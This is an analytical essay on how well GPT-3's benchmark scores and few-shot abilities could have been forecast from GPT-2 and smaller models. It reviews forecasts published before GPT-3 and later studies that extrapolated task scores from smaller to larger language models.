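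Brown and colleagues chart the average over 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, with a warning not to treat it as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself. The chart has no printed values, but their appendix lists the individual scores. It has 41 rows marked as accuracy, and exact match on SQuAD, a reading test, presumably makes the 42nd. The averages are:

| Parameters | Zero-shot (%) | Few-shot (%) | Gain (points) |
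|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 23.2 | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 1.3B | 29.2 | 33.6 | 4.4 |
| 13B | 34.3 | 43.6 | 9.3 |
| 175B | 42.7 | 57.4 | 14.7 |

Two tests distort the top row. Every model scores exactly 0% zero-shot on WiC, a two-way test of word meaning where guessing would score 50%, so the zeros must come from how the test collected answers. The smallest model, with 125M parameters, also scores 0% zero-shot on CB, a three-way test of whether a passage supports a statement. Without these two tests, including examples in the prompt lowers the 125M model's average by 0.3 points and raises GPT-3's by 13.2.

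Three-fifths of GPT-3's gain from examples comes from 15 tests that the team invented for the GPT-3 paper: ten in arithmetic and five in unscrambling words. On the other 27 tests, the gain averages about 9 points. Examples do help larger models more, but how much more depends heavily on which tests are averaged, and the GPT-2 paper had none of those 15.

### Tests that GPT-2 never took

Each arithmetic test has 2,000 random problems in plain English, such as "What is 31 plus 46?", and counts only exactly correct answers. A few-shot prompt has 50 solved problems. On two-digit addition, the few-shot scores from the smallest model to the largest are 2.0, 4.1, 3.5, 4.5, 8.9, 11.9, 55.5 and 100%. (Answering 99 every time would get about 1%, since 99 is the most common sum.)

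The last column below extends a straight line, fitted by least squares to the four smallest models, to 175 billion parameters.

| Task, few-shot (%) | 125M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B | Line's forecast for 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 | 9.0 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 9.2 | 94.2 | 0.8 |
| Four-digit addition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 25.5 | under 0.1 |
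| Removing symbols | 0.1 | 4.2 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 | 11.8 |
| Reversing a word | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Other formulas don't make the forecast accurate. For two-digit addition, the power law in the error rate gives 8.8% and the logistic curve gives 18.5%. Even with results from models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, more than four times GPT-2's size, the straight line gives 12% and the logistic curve 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.5%. The same fits give 18% and 36% for GPT-3.

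Four-digit addition and reversing a word are harder still to forecast, because the small models' scores don't even indicate which task a larger model will do better. At 1.3 billion parameters, the model got none of the addition problems right and 0.17% of the reversals. At 175 billion, it got 25.5% of the additions and 0.44% of the reversals. A score near zero can rise steeply or stay there as models grow, and the small models' scores don't indicate which will happen.

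Scoring only exact answers may hide some steady progress. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right independently with the same probability. At a probability of 0.5 it gets 12.5% of the answers right, and at 0.9 it gets 73%, so a gradual improvement in digit accuracy looks like a sudden jump in correct answers. A forecaster with GPT-2 could have scored each digit separately, but would still have had to guess how far digit accuracy would improve.

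Memorised sums are unlikely to explain the steep rise. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also found that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation. That is weak evidence by itself, since a model that applied memorised single-digit sums column by column would make the same mistake. But 45% of random two-digit additions need a carry from the units column, so a model that never carried could not score 100%.

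The model size at which accuracy starts to rise also depends on the prompt. With one example instead of 50, the 13-billion-parameter model scores 73.0% on two-digit addition, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model scores 19.6% instead of 11.9%. Both models did worse with more examples, although GPT-3 did better.

Results on at least one of the new tests changed gradually with model size instead of jumping. Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people per model to judge whether short news articles were written by a person or a machine. Chance accuracy was 50%, and the judges were right 76% of the time for the 125M model, 62% for 1.3 billion, 55% for 13 billion and 52% for 175 billion. A straight line fitted to the four smallest models (125M to 1.3 billion), on a log scale of size, predicts 38% for the largest, but a forecaster who stopped the line at chance would have been nearly right. Forecasters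 could have extended this trend from GPT-2 if somebody had collected the same judgements for its four sizes.

### Tasks that hardly improved

In WiC, a model sees the same word in two sentences and must decide whether it has the same meaning in both. With examples in the prompt, the eight models score between 49.8% and 55.3%, with no clear trend. GPT-3 got the 55.3% on the development data, but it scored 49.4%, which is chance level, on the official test set. The team tried several phrasings of the question and none worked well. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a far smaller model, scored 69.6%, so the task isn't impossible for a language model.

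In ANLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets about 33%. The dataset consists of questions that existing models got wrong, collected in three rounds.

| ANLI round, few-shot (%) | 125M | 1.3B | 13B | 175B | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 36.8 | 73.8 |
| 2 | 35.7 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 34.0 | 50.7 |
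| 3 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 48.3 |

On round 3 of Adversarial NLI, GPT-3 scores 40.2%, which is almost half of the way from chance to the best system's score. Brown and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 1.2 points for that round, so the improvement is real. On round 2, the model with 175 billion parameters does no better than the one with 125 million.

A forecast that said only that scores would go up would have been right about these tasks. In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 beats the 1.3-billion-parameter model on all 42 accuracy benchmarks. But the gain is under five points on five of them (WiC, the three rounds of ANLI and reversing words), so a forecast of useful performance on every task would have been wrong.

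A larger model can score lower than a smaller one zero-shot. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scores 62.4%, the 2.7-billion-parameter model 67.1% and GPT-3 60.5%. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scores 77.5%.

Brown and colleagues suspect that comparing two pieces of text is hard for models that read only from left to right. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both read this way, whereas BERT can use the words on both sides. If the suspicion is right, someone in 2019 might have guessed from GPT-2's design that a larger version would do relatively poorly on these tasks, but not from its scores, because the GPT-2 paper did not test comparing two sentences.

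### What somebody could have measured in 2019

OpenAI released the 774M-parameter model in August 2019 and the 1.5B-parameter model in November, so outsiders had all four GPT-2 sizes for more than six months before the GPT-3 paper. They could have run each task with zero, one, four, sixteen or more examples and plotted the gain against model size. GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens would have limited prompt length, a restriction that *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) notes for GPT-2 XL, the largest version.

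The four smallest GPT-3 models give a rough idea of what this experiment would have produced, since they cover almost the same range of sizes. Fitting a straight line to their gains and extending it to 175 billion parameters gives:

| Task | Forecast gain (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 38.3 | 10.2 |
| CoQA | 12.9 | 3.5 |
| Natural Questions | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| TriviaQA | 34.9 | 6.9 |
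| SAT analogies | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| Removing symbols | 11.7 | 58.9 |

The Natural Questions forecast is exact to one decimal place, but that has to be luck given the other five rows. Still, all six lines slope upward, so the experiment would probably have shown that larger models benefit more from examples. That was one of the main findings of the GPT-3 paper, and apparently anyone with GPT-2 and some patience could have found it. The results might not have been encouraging, though. The LAMBADA line crosses zero at about 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2, so most of the available models would have done worse on that task with examples than without.

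GPT-2's results could have differed from these, because it learned from different text. Researchers later tested GPT-2 with small numbers of examples, mostly on classification. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) used all four sizes of GPT-2 and training sets of 4, 16 and 64 examples as well as the full data, though its main experiments used GPT-2 Large with 16 examples. *Prompt-Augmented Linear Probing* (2022) describes in-context learning as known to work poorly, or not at all, on relatively small models. It instead trained simple classifiers on GPT-2 Large's output, with four examples per class. On MNLI, another three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, the standard classifiers it used for comparison scored between 33% and 35%, about the same as guessing.

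Classification tasks may also be the wrong ones for measuring the gain. *Compositional Exemplars* found that fewer, carefully selected examples worked better for most classification tasks, while more examples worked better for tasks that require a written answer. Some of the GPT-3 family's largest gains are also on tasks with written answers.

GPT-2 results don't always carry over to larger models. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) trained a program to pick which examples go into the prompt. The method generally worked on GPT-2, but the paper reports negative results on GPT-3 and cautions against general claims based on GPT-2. It also cites earlier work, including the GPT-3 paper, as showing that the benefit of adding examples shrinks beyond four. GPT-3's scores on Natural Questions fit that pattern, rising 8.4 points with the first example and only 6.9 more with the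 next 63.

Newer small models behave much like the small GPT-3 models. *Small Language Models* (2024), a survey, tested models on eight tasks and found that five examples raised accuracy by 2.1% on average. Larger models gained more, and some small ones lost accuracy. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) cites similar findings and suggests that extra examples can add noise and dilute the useful ones.

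The 2024 survey also found that examples made almost no difference to any model's scores on HellaSwag or on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The same is true of the GPT-3 family, whose few-shot and zero-shot scores differ by at most 1.4 points on each test. An experiment on GPT-2 would therefore have had a good chance of identifying the tasks where examples make little difference, but it could not have predicted how much they would help on the others.

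## Who published a forecast before GPT-3 appeared

Anyone with GPT-2's scores could have worked out a forecast for a much larger model, so this section counts only forecasts that someone wrote down or stated publicly before the GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020. The forecast must also concern what the model would do, not only its size. Several candidates are web pages whose authors kept editing them, so their dates need careful checking.

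Before GPT-3 appeared, several people predicted that a larger model would do better, and one paper gave a formula for its loss. Nobody seems to have published a predicted benchmark score for a model of GPT-3's size, or a prediction that such a model would pick up tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

### What OpenAI predicted

OpenAI had the most information, and it predicted improvement with more compute and data in its GPT-2 announcement. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, said in the same month that the company intended to keep scaling the model up, according to Gwern's *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, a web page about retraining GPT-2 to write verse. In these statements, neither OpenAI nor Brockman named a test on which the larger model would improve or predicted by how much.

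In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling-law paper with a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size or training compute. For GPT-3's training compute, the prediction was about 2% off the curve that OpenAI later fitted. This is the only numerical forecast published before GPT-3 that turned out close to right, but Kaplan and colleagues left open what a model with that loss could do.

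Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" and the GPT-3 paper, so the people who published the formula were about to train the model that would test it. Their involvement doesn't make the formula less accurate, but it does make it partly a design calculation. It also meant that a reader in January 2020 couldn't tell whether the team privately expected more than it had published.

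In February 2020 *MIT Technology Review* reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's next project was a system trained on images, text and other data with enormous computing resources. A small team had started on it, and OpenAI's leaders thought it the most promising route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities. The report is good evidence that they believed in scale before GPT-3 appeared. It is a poor forecast of GPT-3, because GPT-3 learned only from text and the report contains no scores. The project may well have been a different one.

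### Six guesses from March 2019

The most specific forecast from outside OpenAI came on 21 March 2019, about five weeks after GPT-2 was announced. A user of an online forum posted six questions about GPT-3 and guessed the answers to most of them. After the GPT-3 paper appeared, the same user graded the guesses.

| Question | Guess in March 2019 | What happened | The user's own mark |
|---|---|---|---|
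| When will it appear? | 2020 | May 2020 | True |
| Will OpenAI make it and advertise it? | Not publicly known until 2021, though other companies may build open versions first | OpenAI published the paper in May 2020 | False |
| What data will it learn from? | 400 GB of text, plus pictures | Text only, with 570 GB from Common Crawl alone | True for text, false for pictures |
| What will it be able to do? | Translate, draw pictures from text and describe pictures, at 70% of human performance | It handles only text | False for pictures |
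| How many parameters? | 100 billion to a trillion | 175 billion | True |
| How much compute? | No idea | Several thousand petaflop/s-days | None |

The parameter guess is impressive. GPT-2 was 13 times larger than its predecessor, and another increase of that size would have given about 20 billion parameters. The user's lowest figure was five times that. The range was wide, with its top ten times its bottom, but it excluded every model announced by early 2020.

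The mark for text data is a little generous. The guess was 400 gigabytes, but the user supported the mark with a passage from the GPT-3 paper that lists the filtered Common Crawl text as 570 GB, or roughly 400 billion tokens. The two 400s are in different units. The guess was still within a factor of 1.5 for that part of the data, which is close for a guess made 14 months ahead.

Only the user's guess about abilities matters here, and it is the weakest. The user was wrong about pictures and right that GPT-3 can translate, but GPT-2 could already translate badly. The figure of "70% of human performance" can't be checked without a test and a human score on it, and BLEU has no agreed human score. On other tasks, 70% would have been too low for CoQA, where GPT-3's zero-shot F1 is 92% of the human score, and too high for the second round of ANLI, where GPT-3 did barely better than guessing. The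 user didn't mention learning from examples in the prompt.

A commenter replying to the user's marking thought it was reasonable to expect OpenAI to work on pictures, but usefully argued that the user had assumed pictures and GPT-3 would be one project, when OpenAI could run them separately. It would have been safer to split the guesses and to predict outcomes that could come about in many ways, such as a model with more than 100 billion parameters or computer-written articles at a human level. The second would also have been easy to check against Brown and colleagues' test of whether people could recognise GPT-3's news articles.

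### Readers of GPT-2's output

Some of the early predictions came from people who had used GPT-2 rather than from its scores.

Gwern began retraining the smallest GPT-2 on about three million lines of old poetry in February 2019. He did the same with the 345M model in May and, with a collaborator, with the largest model after OpenAI released it that November. He judged that each larger model wrote better poems, so this was in effect a scaling experiment on an ability that no benchmark covered.

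He concluded from this and from OpenAI's published samples, in *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, that the GPT-2 sizes showed no sign of reaching a natural limit and that developers could make such models much larger before the gains ran out. He imagined a far bigger "GPT-2-enormous" and wrote that its poetry would be a "staggering" improvement over the smallest model's. A later note on the page says the projections were right, because GPT-3, without any retraining on poetry, writes poems as good as or better than those from his retrained 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

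It's hard to know how much credit to give this forecast. The passage calls the largest GPT-2 "unreleased", which dates that part to before November 2019. But the next sentence or two describe results from after the release, so the page doesn't show when each claim was written. The same person also made the prediction and judged the poems. Still, the prediction was about something GPT-3 could write, and the comparison is demanding because only one of the two models had been trained specifically on poetry.

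Scott Alexander drew the opposite conclusion at first. In *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he recalled trying the small public version of GPT-2 and failing to get rhyme or metre out of it. He had taken this for a fundamental limitation, on the theory that a program that has never heard sound can't work out rhythm from strings of letters. Gwern's retrained version persuaded him that he had been wrong and that the model had only lacked training data. (Gwern's own claim was more modest: he found "some" rhyming.)

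Both versions of GPT-2 in this episode had 117 million parameters, so it is not evidence about the effect of size. It does show how easily someone can mistake a small model's failure for a permanent limit of the method. Alexander withdrew his claim within a month of GPT-2's announcement. A forecaster who left an ability out of a GPT-3 forecast because GPT-2 lacked it would have made the same mistake.

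Gwern's *2019 News*, a review of the year published by the time of his January 2020 newsletter, came closest to naming few-shot learning. He called scaling the theme of 2019 and wrote that it was working well past the point where critics had said size alone would fail. He predicted that a very large network, trained for a long time on a wide variety of tasks, could reach AGI, and he listed zero-shot and few-shot learning among its abilities.

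Gwern's list included few-shot learning, which GPT-3 later showed, but he had a different kind of system in mind. He described a network trained on many kinds of data and tasks, whose abilities come "purely from the ultimate reward signals", meaning that it learns by trying things and receiving a score for the result. GPT-3 received no rewards and was trained only to predict text. Gwern's sentence also gives no date or model size, so a reader couldn't have used it to tell whether few-shot learning would appear at ten billion parameters or ten trillion.

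His *January 2020 News* (2020) is more directly about language models. In a one-line comment on the scaling-law paper, he wrote that larger models show predictable gains and appear to be nowhere near saturation, then added "onwards to GPT-3?" He connected the formula to the model by name four months before GPT-3 appeared. He still gave no figure, though he could have calculated one from the formula by assuming a size or a training budget.

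The same newsletter lists Google's work on Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, which could have helped forecast an ability. Google had just reported that the lower a version's perplexity was, the more sensible and specific people found its conversation, and that the relationship was nearly linear. Someone could have taken a future model's loss from Kaplan and colleagues and used Google's line to estimate how well the model would converse. The estimate would have been rough, because the two papers use different text and units, but it would have been a number for an ability that people care about. Gwern noticed the relationship and wrote that the loss seemed ultimately a flawed metric, though perhaps nobody was near its limits yet.

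### How the believers read the spring of 2020

Even Gwern, an enthusiast, was less confident by then than the newsletter might suggest. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he wrote after the GPT-3 paper, he says the result surprised him. He had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters, and thought it might be hard to justify going beyond that. The large models released since GPT-2, including Megatron-LM, T5, Meena and Turing-NLG, had suggested to him that the curves had started to bend.

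This is a recollection, but I'm inclined to believe it because people don't usually invent memories of being wrong. It also fits the published scores. Turing-NLG's results came out in February, after the newsletter, and looked like a slowdown. So someone who admired the scaling-law paper and wrote "onwards to GPT-3?" in January could reasonably have become less sure by May that scaling would be worthwhile.

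In his essay, Gwern asks whether anyone predicted, quantitatively, that this would happen where it did, and answers, "Not that I know of." Elsewhere he says that the benefits of scale continued "as forecasted by OpenAI". The two remarks are compatible if he means OpenAI's forecast of the loss. He adds that GPT-3's scores on Penn Treebank or LAMBADA would not lead a reader to expect its creative writing. He thinks the few-shot results might, but only for a reader who already considered that kind of learning important. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of the scores would not have predicted what he found most striking about the model.

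Gwern's essay overstates how much the loss fell between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Gwern writes that it halved, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but the first figure is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of 10, and the second comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is 2.30, so the loss fell by about a quarter. This smaller fall makes it even less likely that someone watching only the loss would have predicted GPT-3's new abilities.

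### The forecast that more scale would not help

*Experience Grounds Language* (April 2020) made the clearest published prediction in the other direction, a month before GPT-3 appeared. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued that people learn what words mean by living in a physical and social world, and that a program that learns only from text will miss much of that meaning. They sorted research into five "world scopes": small collections of text, the text of the whole internet, sights and sounds, physical action, and social life. GPT-2 and its successors belong to the second scope.

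Part of their evidence came from the LAMBADA benchmark, where doubling the size of the largest model, from NVIDIA's 8.3 billion parameters to Microsoft's 17 billion, had added about 1.5 points of accuracy. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

Brown and colleagues responded to this extrapolation in the GPT-3 paper. They wrote that making models larger was still promising, since GPT-3 scored 76% on LAMBADA with no examples in the prompt, 8 points above the previous best. This is a convincing answer, although part of the improvement came from GPT-3's better training rather than its size.

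GPT-3 reached 76% on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. Bisk and colleagues' claim about what it takes to understand language could still be true despite that 8-point gain, and they could also have pointed to GPT-3's chance-level results on whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. But they had offered LAMBADA as a sign that scaling was nearly exhausted, and they were proved wrong about that within weeks.

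Like the optimists, they assumed that the gain between two model sizes represented the trend, and extended it. Two scores 1.5 points apart, each with a standard error of more than half a point, could not support a conclusion about orders of magnitude.

### Grading the candidates

Each row of this table has one advance statement, with its grade on the three kinds of forecast.

| Source and date | Direction | Number | New ability |
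|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, February 2019 | Right | None | None |
| Forum user, March 2019 | No explicit claim | Right on parameters; "70% of human performance" can't be checked | Wrong on pictures; no mention of few-shot learning |
| Gwern on poetry, 2019 | Right | None | Better verse, by his own judgement |
| Gwern's *2019 News* | Right | None | Few-shot learning, but in a system trained on rewards |
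| Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | Right for the loss | Close for the loss | None |
| *January 2020 News* | Right | None | None |
| *MIT Technology Review*, February 2020 | No explicit claim | None | Training on images, which GPT-3 didn't have |
| Bisk and colleagues, April 2020 | Wrong on LAMBADA | None | None |

The "Right" grades are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. Many people who had just seen GPT-2 do better than GPT expected larger models to do better still, and none of them said what result would have proved them wrong.

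Searches of Metaculus, a website where members of the public put probabilities on future events, found no question from before 28 May 2020 about GPT-3's benchmark scores or about few-shot learning in language models. Searches of commentary on GPT-2 from 2019 and early 2020 found no forecast of a benchmark score either. Forum comments and social-media posts are hard to search, so somebody may have written down a good forecast that nobody has found since.

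In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing power to predict that computers suited to humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. Gwern cites him as proof that the progress of the 2010s was easy to predict for anyone who listened to the right people. Moravec did well on hardware, and he also anticipated that researchers would have to wait until it became cheap, because nobody would give them a supercomputer for such work. But he forecast when machines would be powerful enough, and no one could derive a reading-comprehension score from that. Yudkowsky has similarly objected that forecasts like Moravec's were accurate about computing power but had no known connection to what AI would be able to do with it.

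### Testimony from OpenAI's staff

People involved in a success often say afterwards that they expected it. *The Scaling Hypothesis* names Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Amodei, then a research leader there, among the few who believed in scaling when most of the field didn't. The essay quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas already existed and that what had been missing was the conviction that they would work with enough data and compute.

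In that passage, Sutskever was explaining in hindsight how neural networks in general came to succeed, not forecasting GPT-3. He says the field had lacked "a lot of supervised data", meaning examples that people have labelled with the right answers, whereas GPT-3 learned from unlabelled text.

Another of the quotations does predate GPT-3, by about a year. In the summer of 2019 Sutskever said that if you give a network the compute and the data, "it will do amazing things". He had access to OpenAI's results and the prediction was sincere, but it would also have come true if GPT-3 had been good at translation and hopeless at arithmetic, or the reverse. Brockman's remark that his team kept waiting to hit a wall and never did was about OpenAI's work on a video game, where a program learned by playing. It helps explain why the company's staff trusted scale, but it didn't concern language.

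I would treat such statements as fairly good evidence of what people believed, because OpenAI acted on the belief. A company that expected no improvement would not have used several thousand petaflop/s-days of compute to train one model. But these statements tend to come from people who turned out to be right. Researchers who were equally convinced about some other approach, and wrong, are rarely asked what they expected. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, also calls strong gains in few-shot learning a plausible hypothesis that needed testing, which is not how people write about a result they had already forecast.

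In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, Gwern recalls that most people were disappointed when the GPT-3 paper came out, because an enormous model had raised benchmark scores only moderately. Half a year later, by his account, researchers were saying that they had predicted the result all along and that anyone could have got it by extrapolating. Gwern is a partisan in this argument and names none of these researchers, but anyone who had predicted the result could answer him by producing the prediction.

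### The challenge of 2021

Gwern asked for a forecast published before GPT-3 in the 2021 discussion where Barnett had argued that GPT-3 mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank. Barnett wrote that at the usual pace "we" would have expected similar results about two years later, and he didn't find it very shocking that GPT-3 had arrived a year or two early.

Gwern asked who "we" were and requested a link to anyone who had predicted in 2018 that GPT-2's behaviour would appear at about 1.5 billion parameters, and few-shot learning after roughly another tenfold increase. He added that if such things were easy to predict, Barnett should be able to say what the best systems would do in November 2023.

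Barnett replied that by "we" he meant competent observers in 2018 who predict milestones by extending trends on charts. He answered no to the question about a link, and objected that Gwern was asking "a different and far more specific question" than whether language models would reach roughly GPT-3's measured level. He said people generally make very few specific predictions about these things, and that he had been trying to change that by writing questions for Metaculus.

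Gwern and Barnett each had a point. Gwern's request was too strict, because GPT-2 didn't exist in 2018. A fair request would have covered the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the forum user's guess of 100 billion to a trillion parameters would then have been a partial answer. Barnett's easier question had no documented answer either. He could show that a line through past Penn Treebank results passed near GPT-3's, but he didn't produce anyone who had used that line in 2018 to publish a forecast for 2020.

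Barnett also argued that the absence of predictions counts against a theory only if the people who held it were making predictions at the time. If gradualists had said that GPT-3's abilities were impossible or very unlikely, that would have counted against their view, but he knew of no such statements. By this argument, gradualism didn't fail, but it didn't succeed in advance either, because it had produced no predictions that could turn out to be right.

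Another participant restated Gwern's position as saying that the trend is steady, but that it is surprising which abilities appear at which points along it. Barnett found this reasonable but thought it suspicious that the quantity that supposedly jumps is always hard to measure. He suggested choosing something measurable that also reflects real quality, such as the human ratings in Google's Meena paper, and predicting a jump in that. GPT-3's arithmetic scores are an example of what he was asking for, and he had allowed that arithmetic might be an exception. But everyone in the discussion had already seen those scores.

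## How the same kind of extrapolation has done since 2020

A single forecast can be right or wrong by chance, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 alone can't show whether extrapolating task scores from smaller models to larger ones is a sound method. People have since extrapolated many more such curves. Some published the curve before the larger model existed, and others fit the curve without the larger model's scores and then checked it against them.

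### Two attempts to extend GPT-3's curves

Within months of the GPT-3 paper, two people extrapolated its scores to models that nobody had trained. Both could use all eight GPT-3 models, whose sizes span a factor of 1,400, compared with 13 for the four GPT-2 models.

The shorter attempt, the forum post *Predictions for GPT-N* (2020), sorted 63 benchmark results from the paper's appendix by how they rose with model size. It formally compared a line with a curve for a few results and sorted the rest by eye.

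| Trend with size | Examples |
|---|---|
| Levelling off | HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, CoQA, WiC, translation |
| Straight line | TriviaQA, BoolQ, SuperGLUE (a suite of eight language tests) |
| Accelerating | Arithmetic, removing symbols, reversing words |
| Unclear | SAT analogies, Winograd schemas, ANLI |

The writer concluded that about half of the skills would gain little from larger models, and estimated the model size at which each task that was improving in a straight line would reach 100%. One reader replied that scores on LAMBADA and CoQA were already close to human level, and that accuracy has to level off somewhere below 100%. Another thought the tasks that were levelling off might still improve sharply, as arithmetic had. The "accelerating" label was generous for word reversal, since GPT-3 got almost none of the words right.

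Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) is the more careful attempt. He grouped GPT-3's few-shot results into 11 categories and rescaled each so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable score (his guess for translation was 55 BLEU). He gave every category equal weight, because arithmetic has ten benchmarks and would otherwise dominate the average. This removes much of the acceleration in OpenAI's chart of average scores.

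Finnveden then plotted scores against the loss instead of the number of parameters. All eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which was far more than the small ones needed and barely enough for the largest. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a line fitted against size would understate what a larger, properly trained model could gain. He fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to the plot of scores against loss, and used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute each loss would require.

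He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90%. He preferred the S-curves as a middle guess, though he thought they were more likely to be too low than too high. He forecast that near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would take at least 1,000 times more compute, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times more compute were enough, but he thought 100,000 to a million times more was more likely than not to be enough.

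Finnveden also judged that GPT-3 was in line with the trend in the smaller models, except on arithmetic and unscrambling words. This seems to conflict with the finding that curves fitted to the four smallest models forecast the largest one badly, but he was looking at averages and could already see all eight points.

### PaLM against the 2020 curves

In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, using roughly eight times GPT-3's training compute. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden kept the S-curves he had fitted to the GPT-3 family and added PaLM's scores.

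Average performance was on the trend. Scores on SuperGLUE were above their trend, and scores on common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on theirs. Scores on filling in or completing passages, Winograd schemas and factual questions were below theirs. ANLI scores, which had barely changed across the GPT-3 family, improved a lot.

Finnveden didn't rely much on the average, because the weighting of the categories was arbitrary. He also had to infer PaLM's loss from its size and data, since Google hadn't reported it. PaLM came two years after GPT-3, with improvements to the method that should have lifted it above a curve based on 2020 technology, so he thought it looked more like a result below the trend.

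The results partly match the forum post's predictions, as far as the categories can be compared. The post predicted that passage completion would level off, and that group, which includes LAMBADA and HellaSwag, did fall short. Factual questions, which include TriviaQA, also fell short, although the post had extrapolated them along a straight line.

The cost estimates needed revising sooner than the curves did. DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model showed that Kaplan and colleagues' recipe trained large models on too little text, so developers could get better results from the same compute. Finnveden agreed that his benchmark forecasts should therefore come true earlier than he had said, but he didn't calculate how much earlier, partly because the two papers' losses weren't comparable.

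### Forecasts with measured errors

The PaLM comparison is a chart without error sizes. Researchers at Apple have measured them. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted this formula:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

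$Q$ is the accuracy as a fraction, $C$ is the training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ come from the fit. Suppose a model scores 50%, so that $-\ln Q$ is 0.69, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts that number by 30%. The score is then about 62% with ten times the compute and 71% with a hundred times. The formula can follow an S-shape and never passes 100%. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero.

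They fitted the formula only to the smaller training runs, then used it to forecast the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. It was 0.5 on a set of science questions, 2.6 on both LAMBADA and TriviaQA, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

This is a short extrapolation. The team trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and 6.7 times the compute allows only about 2.5 times the parameters. In effect, they forecast a 17-billion-parameter model from models of up to about 7 billion.

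They also tested a curve with more adjustable constants. It fit the smaller models' scores more closely than the simple formula did, but its forecasts were slightly worse. The parabola through GPT-2's LAMBADA scores failed in the same way, but by much more.

Krajewski and colleagues then tried forecasting in two steps, first from compute to the probability that a model gives the right answers, then from that probability to accuracy. The errors were about three times those of the direct formula (4.4 to 4.7 points, against 1.5 in that comparison). The team thinks the errors compounded, with the second step magnifying errors from the first. Forecasting through the loss had worked better on GPT-2's LAMBADA scores, but few benchmarks are tied so closely to the loss.

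The formula is less accurate when extrapolating as far as GPT-3. Fitted to the four smallest models in the GPT-3 family, it forecasts that GPT-3 will score 89.0% on zero-shot LAMBADA (actual 76.2%), 91.7% on Winograd schemas (actual 88.3%) and 49.8% on few-shot Natural Questions (actual 29.9%). On Natural Questions, Apple's rule of ignoring models that score less than five points above chance would remove the two smallest models and lower the forecast to 34.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the formula assumes a fixed ratio of text to parameters, while in the GPT-3 family that ratio falls from 2,400 tokens per parameter to 1.7.

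A team led from the Allen Institute for AI got similar precision at a similar distance. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) forecast the scores of OLMo 2 13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model, from models with 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters. The largest of these was 17 times the size of the smallest, a slightly wider range than GPT-2's, but OLMo 2 13B was only 4 times the size of the largest. On four of their 30 tasks, including TriviaQA, the forecasts missed by about 2 to 3% of the true score.

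Heineman and colleagues also measured how much a model's score varies near the end of training. For models with a billion parameters, accuracy on one set of science questions varied by 1.7 points over the final 30 saved versions. Tasks on which the 13-billion-parameter model's score varied more were harder to forecast (correlation 0.65). Even a perfect forecast of the trend would miss by about the size of this variation. OpenAI published one score for each GPT-2 and GPT-3 model, so outsiders can't tell how much those models' scores varied.

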